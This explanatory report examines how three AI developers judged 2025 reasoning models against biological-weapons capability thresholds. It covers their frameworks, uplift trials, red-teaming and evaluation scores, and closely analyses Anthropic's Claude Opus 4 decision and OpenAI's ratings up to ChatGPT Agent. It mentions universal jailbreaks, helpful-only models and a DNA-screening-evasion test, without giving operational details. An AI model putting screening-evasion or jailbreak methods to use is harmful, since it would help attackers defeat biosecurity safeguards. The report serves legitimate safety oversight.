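# Reasoning models and the biological-risk thresholds of 2025: declarations, safeguards and timing

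## Dangerous-capability thresholds before the 2025 releases

Several AI developers have set capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of capability at which they must strengthen a model's safeguards. In biology, these thresholds depend on how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Between May and August 2025, three developers each reported for the first time that one of their models was at or near such a threshold.

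Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had applied to any earlier model. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it "could not rule out" the need for them. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts on a user's behalf, as having High capability in biology and chemistry, though it conceded that it had no "definitive evidence" of this. In August it treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, the same way. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that month, and the model triggered the company's early warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company could not at first rule out that the model had reached the danger level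 itself, but later analysis convinced it that the model had not.

In February, OpenAI judged in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". In June, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, told Axios that he expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025).

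### Why reasoning matters for laboratory planning

All of these systems are reasoning models, which are language models trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI calls the written-out steps a chain of thought. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. Deep research, the product behind the February warning, ran on an early version of o3, and OpenAI trained it on browsing tasks. Some tasks had a known right answer, others were open-ended and came with a marking scheme, and a second model graded the attempts. Through this training, deep research learned to search, read files, run code for calculations and change course when it found something unexpected.

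Whether these capabilities matter for biological weapons depends on what makes such weapons hard to make. After consulting biosecurity experts, Anthropic described the work as requiring extensive knowledge and skill, prone to failure, and often stuck at one or more bottleneck steps. On this view, an AI model could add most by helping with slow processes over many exchanges, and little by supplying a single fact. A chatbot that recites textbook material can't help a beginner when the plan goes wrong, whereas a model that can keep track of a long plan, consult sources, check a calculation and suggest why a step failed is closer to an experienced colleague. It is a separate and harder question whether such written advice would enable a beginner to do the laboratory work.

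### The three policies

Three documents governed the 2025 decisions. Google published version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) on 4 February. OpenAI followed with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. All three companies define their biological threshold by uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with their other resources.

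| | Anthropic: CBRN-3 | OpenAI: High | Google DeepMind: CBRN uplift 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the threshold | Ability to "significantly help" such people "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Significant help with "dual-use scientific protocols", giving "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event" |
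| Whose uplift | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A "low-resourced actor" |
| Baseline for comparison | Online resources as of 2023, with funding and up to a year to spend | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | No use of generative AI |
| What crossing requires | ASL-3 standards for deployment and for security | Misuse safeguards before external release, and security controls, both at the High standard | Security at about level 2 on a scale from the research organisation RAND; a written safety case before general release |
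| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and an outside trust before deployment | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse the decision | Internal governance councils, which approve the response plan and the safety case |

The thresholds are similar but differ in important ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both focus on novices with basic technical training and no specialist experience. Google specifies the actor's resources but not their training, so its definition could include an expert group with little money. OpenAI limits its threshold to known biological or chemical threats and handles nuclear and radiological risks separately, as a research topic. Anthropic's wording is slightly inconsistent, since the main table refers to people who "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon and the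 appendix refers to "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. Under the appendix's wording, strong help with a single stage might be enough to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's reason for using a 2023 baseline is roughly that if each new model were compared with what is available today, it would look harmless beside recent competitors, and the total risk could rise without any model crossing the threshold. Anthropic admits that the comparison with 2023 is hard to make in practice and says it is unsure exactly where to put the threshold. It shares its list of specific capabilities that would trigger stronger protection only with bodies such as government AI safety institutes, so an outside reader cannot check a declaration against the list.

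Anthropic and OpenAI each also set a higher level. Anthropic's CBRN-4 covers substantial uplift to moderately resourced state weapons programmes. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

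Google adds "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold, a score set low enough that a model should reach it before it reaches the critical level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google DeepMind must assess how close the model is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, which may include pausing deployment or further development.

### How developers test for uplift

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, which hides what it can do. Developers therefore test a "helpful-only" version, which has no refusal training. Anthropic requires tests on models without such safety mechanisms because it assumes that attackers may bypass them or steal the model. OpenAI asks for a test version that almost never refuses, and treats even its best result as a lower bound because better prompting or tools may later reveal more capability.

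The tests that take the least work to run are sets of questions. To test deep research, OpenAI used six sets in chemistry and biology, ranging from a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge to questions that require long written answers. Several covered troubleshooting laboratory protocols and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that experts seldom write down. Google DeepMind asks each multiple-choice question repeatedly with the options shuffled, to control for chance and for any bias toward a particular position. It considers the knowledge in such questions necessary but not sufficient for causing harm, so a low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can search the web may find published answers, so OpenAI blocks the sites that hold them and writes questions that it never publishes.

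An agentic task gives the model tools and a goal and leaves it to choose the steps. OpenAI wants to know whether a model can use relevant tools directly, for instance to order materials online, as well as whether it gives useful information. Results depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that connects the model to its tools and manages its work. A poor scaffold makes a capable model look weak, so OpenAI specifies the best scaffolds currently available.

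In expert red-teaming, specialists pose as attackers and try to get useful help from the model. Google DeepMind has experts design detailed scenarios and divide them into stages, each with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. The experts then judge whether the model gave the imagined actor anything beyond that. This method catches things that a fixed question set misses, such as whether advice stays coherent over a long conversation. But it depends on the judgement of a few people, and an expert may find it hard to see an answer as a beginner would.

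Human uplift trials come closest to measuring what the thresholds describe. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model and compare how well they do. Some trials stop at a written plan, while others test participants in a laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran a laboratory trial with novices and a control group limited to the internet, co-funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Such trials are expensive, and new models can come out before the results are final. The Panoplia trial included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but by November 2025 Google DeepMind was using its preliminary results to help judge Gemini 3 Pro. The thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic are also meant to measure uplift against the tools of 2021 or 2023. A control group on today's internet has more to draw on, so a trial could find less uplift than it would against those older tools.

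### Ruling out and ruling in

Most of these tests are better at showing that a model is below a threshold than that it is above one. A test designed to show that a model is below a threshold is called a rule-out test. A model that cannot answer basic questions about a protocol will not guide a novice through it, so the tester can rule it out as a danger. If the model answers them well, the tester can no longer rule it out on that basis, but has not shown that it is dangerous. Ruling it in would take positive evidence that novices with the model get substantially further towards a weapon.

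To keep a model under ASL-2, its ordinary standard, Anthropic must make an affirmative case that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If it cannot, it acts as though the model has crossed the threshold. In a footnote, the company anticipates that there might be a substantial period when it cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction, even though models are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

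OpenAI leaves more to judgement. A preset score on an automated test indicates that a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group then reviews all the evidence and can find that the model has crossed, find that it has not, or ask for deeper study. The framework has no general rule that a model must be treated as over a threshold whenever there is doubt. OpenAI's treatment of ChatGPT Agent was therefore a precautionary declaration, meaning a decision to treat a model as over a threshold without having established that it is. Fortune (2025) went further than OpenAI had, saying the High classification meant that the model can help novices create known threats.

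### What a crossing sets in motion

All three policies call for two kinds of protection when a model crosses a threshold. Output safeguards keep users from getting dangerous help. They include refusal training, classifiers that screen questions and answers, monitoring, and account bans. Weight security protects the model's weights, its numerical parameters, from theft. Each is of limited use without the other. For example, a thief who has the weights can run the model without the classifiers and may be able to remove the refusal training.

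The companies differ on how much security novice uplift calls for. Anthropic wants strong protection against most attackers, including organised criminals, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not against a state that specifically targets the company. Google DeepMind recommends a fairly low level of security because it considers the low-resourced actors in its threshold unlikely to be able to steal a model.

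Anthropic's safeguards on model outputs focus on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal one can be reused across many dangerous questions. This focus follows from the experts' account of the work, in which an attacker needs help over many sessions and so gains little from a jailbreak that yields one answer. Anthropic says its ASL-3 measures do not aim to stop people from extracting single, commonly available facts.

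### Legal force

The developers wrote these policies themselves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed such policies in 2023 and later counted twelve developers that had one in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic (2026) still calls its own a "voluntary framework". Two sets of voluntary public commitments backed the policies, the ones companies made to the White House in 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024. No US federal statute required a developer to set a biological threshold or keep to it. The European Union's AI Act began to apply to makers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, after Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent had been released. A Code of Practice accompanies the Act, and METR (2025) used the code's safety chapter that month in writing a sample framework that developers could copy.

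Enforcement in mid-2025 was mostly internal. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review, but only of whether it had followed its procedures. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the outside trust, while OpenAI's leadership decides on changes with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Each company also said it might do less if competitors were less careful. Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would say so and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI reserved a similar right, on condition that it stayed more protective than the rival and did not meaningfully raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

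## How Anthropic decided on Claude Opus 4

In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before Claude Opus 4, under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. Even with the model's help, nobody in Anthropic's trials had produced a convincing plan, free of critical failures, for acquiring a biological weapon. But the model gave better advice on key steps than earlier models and made fewer critical mistakes, and Anthropic warned in its system card of "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards".

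After that launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger ASL-3 protections on its next most advanced model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It wanted the protections working before its policy might require them, and it expected to need practice in improving them. The test results for Claude Opus 4 therefore did not trigger ASL-3 on their own, though they could still change the justification for it. They would also determine whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4 and how to treat Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time.

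### What Anthropic tested

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models, the company tested several snapshots of each, saved at different points in training. Some had safety training and others were helpful-only. The company included every snapshot's scores in one capability report, so that the report would still show what an earlier snapshot could do if the final version performed worse. Anthropic's internal Frontier Red Team wrote the report, and a second internal team criticised it before the decision.

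The threshold covers four types of weapon, but the published evidence is almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. It left nuclear and radiological testing to an agency of the US Department of Energy and does not publish the results. Anthropic also withholds some biological thresholds and scores because it considers them too sensitive, though it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners.

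These are the main tests it published for the ASL-3 decision:

| Test | Task | Bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | People draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without the model | Uplift of 2.8× or less: acceptable risk. Uplift of 5× or more, or "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more: significant added risk | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Long-form virology, task 1 | The model works through a long task with tools | Below 50%: ASL-3 ruled out. Above 80%: ruled in | 0.83 | 0.55 |
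| Long-form virology, task 2 | As above, with a different agent | As above | 0.72 | 0.635 |
| Knowledge questions | The model answers 33 questions on biological weapons | Match or beat experts on more than 80%, which is 27 questions | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench subset | Four multiple-choice sets on laboratory skills | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Close on three |
| Screening evasion | The model produces designs meant to get past DNA suppliers' checks | A workable design that also evades screening | Not reached | Not reached |
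| Expert red-teaming | Biosecurity specialists seek help with weapons development over three days | The specialists' judgement of whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would raise risk | Substantially more risk in some parts of the process | Some improvement, too little to increase harm |

Anthropic also ran the Virology Capabilities Test, which includes images and on which experts average 22.1%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten that score, so the test could no longer rule out dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic had said the same of the LAB-Bench subset in February.

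### The planning trial

The planning trial was a human uplift trial that went no further than a written plan. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compares seven developers and lists only Anthropic as having conducted a human uplift trial.

Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, along with its extended thinking mode and research tools. Anthropic hired the participants through the outside firms Sepal AI and Mercor. The system card gives few details about them, but Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a related version of the trial in which the novices had a background in science or engineering and no experience in biology. The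 consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed rubric that covered the key steps.

The control group scored 25% ± 13 on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13. Every participant still made critical errors, so none of the plans would have worked as written.

Anthropic reported the uplift as 2.53× for Opus 4 and 1.70× for Sonnet 4. These figures match the ratios of the average scores, allowing for rounding (63 ÷ 25 = 2.52 and 42 ÷ 25 = 1.68). The lower threshold of 2.8× corresponds to an average of 70% in the assisted group (2.8 × 25), seven points above the average for Opus 4's users.

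The upper thresholds, a 5× ratio and a raw uplift of 0.8, appear to have been unreachable. No group can score more than 100%, so with the control group at 25% the largest possible ratio was 100 ÷ 25, or 4×. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, its largest possible value was 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. Either threshold could be reached only if the control group scored 20% or less, and at exactly 20% the other group would need a perfect score. On these definitions, the trial could show that the risk was acceptable or give a result between the lower and upper thresholds, but it could not show significant added risk, however good the model was.

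The February system card suggests how this happened. In it, Anthropic derived the 2.8× and 5× figures for a "real-world" trial, then adopted similar ones for the written trial. A real-world trial ends in success or failure, so a fivefold increase is easy to imagine. If one in a hundred unaided groups succeeded and five in a hundred aided groups did, the uplift would be 5×. The written trial's rubric gives marks for partial work, so even people who are nowhere near a weapon get a quarter of the points, and a perfect score is only four times theirs. Anthropic considered the adopted thresholds conservative because a written trial leaves out obstacles such as hands-on skill and access to materials. That is a fair point about what a high score would mean, but it doesn't help if the trial cannot produce a score that high.

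The 0.8 threshold for "raw uplift" may have been reachable. In February, Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80% in the assisted group would indicate ASL-3 capability. If "raw uplift" in May meant the same criterion, a model could meet it with an uplift of 3.2× over the control group's 25%, and Opus 4's users would have been 17 percentage points short. Anthropic does not define the term in the card, so either reading is possible. The 5× threshold is unreachable on both readings, because five times 25% is more than 100%.

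### How uncertain 2.53× is

With groups this small, chance could have changed the result substantially. Anthropic does not say what its ± figures mean. They may be standard deviations, which describe how far individual scores spread around the average. If so, with eight people in a group, the standard error of each average is 13 ÷ √8, or about 4.6 percentage points. Accounting for both groups' errors in the division gives a 95% range for Opus 4's uplift of very roughly 1.7× to 3.7×.

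If ±13 is instead a 95% confidence interval around each average, the range is wider, about 1.4× to 4.4×. It can go above 4× because the true control average might be lower than 25%. If the figures are standard errors, the range is wider still. The 2.8× bar is well inside the range in every case.

A small change in the control group would have put the result over the threshold. If that group had averaged 22% rather than 25%, the same performance by Opus 4's users would have given 2.86×. In a group of eight, one person scoring 24 points lower would have lowered the average that much.

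The scoring rubric also affects the measured uplift. In February, Anthropic had reported an uplift of about 2.1× for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, based on one trial with outside participants (24% without the model, 50% with it) and one with its own employees (27% and 57%). When Deloitte updated the rubric, the figure for the same model fell to 1.53×. That drop of more than half a point is about twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8× threshold.

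### Why a score under the bar did not rule ASL-3 out

The planning trial's estimate for Opus 4 was 2.53×, below the 2.8× threshold, but its range extended well above the threshold. Anthropic concluded that the result was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Staying at ASL-2 requires a clear margin below the threshold, which the trial did not show.

But Anthropic has not published how far below the threshold a result must be. In February it treated about 2.1× as safely below, and in May it accepted 1.70× for Sonnet 4 but not 2.53× for Opus 4. The cutoff must have been between the results it accepted and the one it did not, and it depended on judgement and on the other tests.

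The long-form virology tasks gave the most reason for concern among those tests. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed them with Deloitte and the scientific consultancy Signature Science. In each task, an AI agent must complete a realistic process from end to end, with one part on design and another on laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it gets every subtask right. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 69.7% on a version of this test under the strictest scoring, which put it in the middle zone, where results are inconclusive.

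Opus 4 scored 0.72 on the second task, also in the middle zone. On the first it scored 0.83, above the 80% bar for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic wrote that this pair of scores "increases our level of concern" but did not explain why it didn't treat the higher one as proof that the model had crossed the threshold. One possible reason is that the 0.83 is labeled "max of 5", apparently the best of five attempts, which is a generous way to score. Another is that most of the improvement over earlier models came from the design part of the tasks and not the laboratory protocols. Still, the 0.83 is the only published result that met a bar for a positive finding, so Anthropic's statement that it could not rule the threshold out looks, if anything, cautiously worded.

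Deloitte staff with long experience in biosecurity also red-teamed the models, holding extended conversations with both helpful-only and standard versions. In February they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made critical errors that would have prevented real-world success. In May they reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain parts of the process, and the company made a weaker claim about the remaining errors, saying they would have prevented success "for many actors". Several outside red-teaming partners also told Anthropic that Opus 4 performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

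The knowledge questions, by contrast, gave some evidence that Opus 4's knowledge was below the level of concern. Deloitte staff wrote 33 questions, and outside experts marked the answers by hand. To stand in for a novice it had helped, Opus 4 had to match or beat people with relevant doctorates on 27. It did better than them on 17, about the same as earlier Claude models. Anthropic puts little weight on this result because human marking makes the scores unreliable. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, for example, was 17 in the February card and 18 in the May one. But a gap of ten questions is too large for marking to explain. Opus 4 also failed to complete the screening-evasion task, as did all the other models.

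Anthropic also had a little laboratory evidence. In 2024 it ran a pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no evidence of uplift. Both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for the model to help. Anthropic took this as a sign that practical know-how may be less of an obstacle than many experts think. The pilot predates Opus 4, and with only eight people and simple tasks, it cannot support much of a conclusion in either direction.

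The published evidence supports Anthropic's decision better than it supports either alternative. A high virology score, a worried group of red-teamers and a trial result close to the bar all weigh against the claim that Opus 4 was safely below the threshold. The claim that it had crossed the threshold would have had to be based on written plans that all contained critical errors. Anthropic concedes that it does not know how uplift in a test translates to the real world, and that its best estimates depend on a probabilistic model.

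### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 scored the same as Opus 4 on the knowledge questions and worse on most of the rest. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the rough 95% range for its uplift is 1.1× to 2.5×, below the 2.8× bar. If they are confidence intervals, the top of the range is about 3×. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4 and similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already cleared.

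The case for not requiring ASL-3 for Sonnet 4 has two weaknesses. First, the planning trial used an earlier snapshot of the model, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final version, so the 1.70× result may be too low. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. Second, Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology test, above the 50% threshold Anthropic used to rule ASL-3 out. The company said only that the model remained below the threshold for ruling ASL-3 in. Anthropic therefore let the other evidence outweigh an inconclusive test. This was reasonable given the gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in the planning trial and red-teaming, but it was a judgement based on all the evidence rather than any single score.

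### Why Anthropic ruled ASL-4 out

Anthropic's policy requires it to rule out that a model needs ASL-4 before releasing it under ASL-3. ASL-4 corresponds to the CBRN-4 threshold, so the tests measured whether the model could assist people who are already experts.

A specialist in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days discussing weapon ideas and design with several helpful-only snapshots. The specialist found some uplift in at least one place. Overall, though, Opus 4 was about as capable as a helpful-only snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been a long way from the threshold. Anthropic also used six computational biology tasks developed with the company Faculty. On four of them, all the models scored clearly below the bar for ruling out ASL-4. On another, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models were above it, but some of the tasks turned out to have published answers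 that a model could look up or remember.

A third test, from SecureBio, asked unusual questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 ± 0.08, against 0.41 ± 0.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic counted only the best of 30 answers to each question, the score rose to 0.81. It preferred the average because an attacker could not tell which of the 30 answers was right. SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 10%, so the test can show only that the models are not improving quickly, not that they are weak. Anthropic warned that if a company compares each model only with the last one, its models can cross a threshold unnoticed through a series of small improvements. It therefore did not use the test as strong evidence.

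These tests were less extensive than those for ASL-3, with one expert where Deloitte had supplied a team, and no human trial. The conclusion is still easier to defend because Opus 4 was further from the threshold. In all the evidence, its performance on expert-level work was close to its predecessor's, although it was clearly better at helping novices.

### Kaplan's explanation

Anthropic released the two models on 22 May. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, explained the decision in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, an article by Billy Perrigo for Time. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Kaplan said, but Anthropic felt it was close enough that it could not rule out the risk of a novice terrorist making a far more destructive weapon than would otherwise be possible. He said the company therefore wanted to lean towards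 caution.

Kaplan justified this by the size of the possible harm. He told Perrigo that most things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, while COVID had killed millions. If one mistake could do that much harm, it makes sense to apply safeguards well before anyone has proof that they are needed, provided they aren't too burdensome. Kaplan also said that Anthropic did not want to affect its customers and had aimed the new safeguards narrowly at the worst weapons.

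Kaplan went further than the system card when he said that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". The published trial does not show this, since every plan in it contained critical failures. Kaplan may have meant the probabilistic model that Anthropic uses to estimate real-world risk, but Anthropic does not explain in the card how that model works, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

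### What became of the provisional status

Anthropic called the decision provisional. It was still evaluating Opus 4 and said in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold. Later documents contain no finding either way.

In August 2025 Anthropic released an update, Claude Opus 4.1. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) explains that the company kept ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure". Anthropic's policy requires full testing only when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through it, which means either a fourfold increase in effective computing power on automated tests in risky areas or six months of accumulated improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic ran automated tests voluntarily and held no new human trial or red-teaming. The model scored 0.86 and 0.67 on the two virology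 tasks, one slightly above Opus 4's score and the other slightly below. These results showed that little had changed, so they could not settle what the May tests had left open.

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the threshold. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, refers to two chemical and biological levels, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 is defined in almost the same words as CBRN-3, but it leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons and covers only weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Judging by the two texts, CB-1 is a narrower version of the old novice threshold.

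Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capability and applies ASL-3 protections to it, but still does not claim to have established that capability. The company considers it "difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes this threshold". It reasons that Opus 5 is more capable than models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, which it had "conservatively treated" as having CB-1 capability. By then, Anthropic had extended the precaution to the Sonnet line, which had stayed at ASL-2 in May 2025.

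Anthropic has also become less interested in whether a model has crossed a threshold. It argues that determining this precisely matters less once the safeguards for that threshold are in place, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. This is partly reasonable, since the result would not change how Anthropic releases the model. But the threshold was supposed to show the company and the public how dangerous a model is, as well as which protections to apply, and a standing precaution settles only which protections to apply. If Anthropic treats every later model like the one before, it never has to resolve the uncertainty about Opus 4.

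Anthropic did make a determination for CB-2, concluding that Opus 5 does not cross that threshold. A model reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main barrier to developing new chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The old CBRN-4 threshold also covered novel weapons, but it was about state programmes and included other kinds of help, such as speeding up existing processes. On automated tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, and slightly better on some, but other evidence led Anthropic to judge Mythos 5 the stronger of the two in this area.

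## How OpenAI moved from o3 to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI approached its High level in more steps than Anthropic took to reach ASL-3. The most relevant steps run from o3-mini in January 2025 to GPT-5 in August. From o3 onwards, OpenAI's classifications changed more than its models' scores on biology tests did.

### Medium ratings and a warning

When OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, in January, the company was still using the first version of its Preparedness Framework. That version had four risk levels, from Low to Critical, and allowed a release only if the model scored Medium or below with its safeguards in place. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, the Safety Advisory Group recommended a CBRN rating of Medium for the model before safeguards.

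In February OpenAI gave deep research the same rating and explained that, in biology, this meant the model could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat. The High rating concerned help to novices, so the two levels differed mainly in how much skill the user needed.

In the same document, OpenAI warned, based on "several of our biology evaluations", that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It expected the models to cross the High threshold "in the near future".

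The scores behind this warning were mixed. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, with images, about experiments that had gone wrong, deep research without its safety training scored 62%. People averaged 40%, and GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 21 points below deep research. On multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, deep research scored 72% with web browsing, above the 80th-percentile expert's 63%. But it did much worse when it had to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory protocol. The best version scored 28% on 108 such questions, while the median for 19 scientists with doctorates was 42%.

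Specialists from the consultancy Signature Science also tried to design new threats with the model's help. They found it better than o1, an earlier reasoning model, at connecting separate pieces of biological knowledge, but it gave no answer they considered both novel and feasible. Another group of experts, who had used the model a little and seen the test results, thought it would not leave the average novice "fully enabled" to create a threat.

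### Why o3 stayed below High

OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April, one day after it updated its framework. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found both models below High in every category. The summary of biology results was nearly the same as in February. The models could help experts with planning, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because such experts already know a great deal. However, it thought the capability might be an early sign of what was coming. OpenAI repeated the "on the cusp" warning word for word, along with the forecast that models would cross the threshold in the near future.

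Because o3 was below the High threshold, OpenAI did not have to write a Safeguards Report, the internal document in which it argues that a model's protections are sufficient. OpenAI still gave o3 an early version of the biological monitoring it later used for ChatGPT Agent.

One of o3's scores makes the April decision harder to explain. A helpful-only version with web browsing scored 43% on the open-ended protocol questions, one point above the median expert. The questions test practical troubleshooting, which is close to what a novice would need, and deep research had scored only 28% on them two months earlier. In July OpenAI reported a lower score for o3, below the expert median, because OpenAI had done more to remove the effect of answers available online. But in April it had only the higher score and still judged o3 to be below High, so matching a typical expert on this test was evidently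 not enough for a High rating.

### The June forecast

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach the High threshold, while o3 remained below it. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, Johannes Heidecke said that some of o3's successors would reach it, though the article noted that OpenAI gave no date for the first one. Heidecke was more worried about people replicating threats that experts already know well than about entirely new ones.

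OpenAI admitted that its capability assessments depended on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon and could not definitively predict misuse. It was investing in laboratory studies of how much models help novices with harmless stand-in tasks. But it was already putting safeguards in place, because it did not think it "acceptable to wait and see" whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough. OpenAI had therefore largely worked out its reasoning for ChatGPT Agent a month before the release.

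What followed is hard to count as a successful prediction, because OpenAI both made the forecast and decided whether it came true, and it had not published a score that would settle the matter.

### How ChatGPT Agent scored

On 17 July, three months after o3, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a model from the same family. It could search and write reports like deep research, use websites through a visual browser like Operator, an earlier OpenAI product, and run code in a terminal. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports the same four biology tests as the o3 card and adds work by outside specialists.

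The table compares ChatGPT Agent's results with those of deep research and o3. The Agent's scores on the virology and protocol questions come from a helpful-only version with browsing.

| Test | Human experts | Deep research (February) | o3 (April) | ChatGPT Agent (July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on five stages of creating a threat | No score published | Above 20% on every stage | Above 20% on every stage | Above 20% on every stage |
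| 350 virology questions with images | 40% average | 62% | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| 108 open-ended protocol questions | 42% median, 54% consensus | 28% | 43%, later revised to below 42% | Highest of the models compared, but below 42% |
| Tacit-knowledge questions | 63% at the 80th percentile, 80% consensus | 72% | Above 63%, not above 80% | Above 63%, not above 80% |

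ChatGPT Agent clearly improved on o3 in only one of these tests, the protocol questions, and that improvement was clear only after OpenAI revised o3's score. ChatGPT Agent still scored below the median expert on that test. On the virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, and GPT-4o had already beaten the human average.

Signature Science tested the version without safeguards for the more serious Critical level. Its experts found that the model summarised published work on new threats well, but did not significantly help them design a novel threat that was both feasible and dangerous. They rated none of the conversations Critical. OpenAI relies on biological tests for its whole "Biological and Chemical" category because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, so these results provide little evidence about chemical risk.

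### What SecureBio found

Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version of the Agent and found a clearer difference from o3. They rated the Agent at about o3's level on tasks that gain little from searching and combining many sources. It did better on tasks that gain more from this, and they thought the improvement gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

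Their strongest numerical evidence came from World-Class Biology, a benchmark that tests knowledge only a few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that depended on finding particular publications and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT Agent answered four correctly, while o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs.

This comparison favours the Agent, because SecureBio chose questions on which o3 did badly. o3 scored 15% on these ten questions, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that it scored 44% on the whole benchmark. The sample is also very small. If o3 had a 15% chance of getting each question right, it would still get at least four right in about one run in twenty. The result suggests that the Agent was better at searching the literature, which OpenAI had built it to do, but does not show that it knew more about biology in general.

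The other comparisons were less favourable. SecureBio gave the Agent 15 hard questions from its Virology Capabilities Test, each of which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and the Agent failed them too. It also did worse than o3 on small samples from two unpublished benchmarks, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. Those two results probably underestimate the Agent, because OpenAI had apparently changed the product during testing so that it answered after a single short step of reasoning instead of after a long search.

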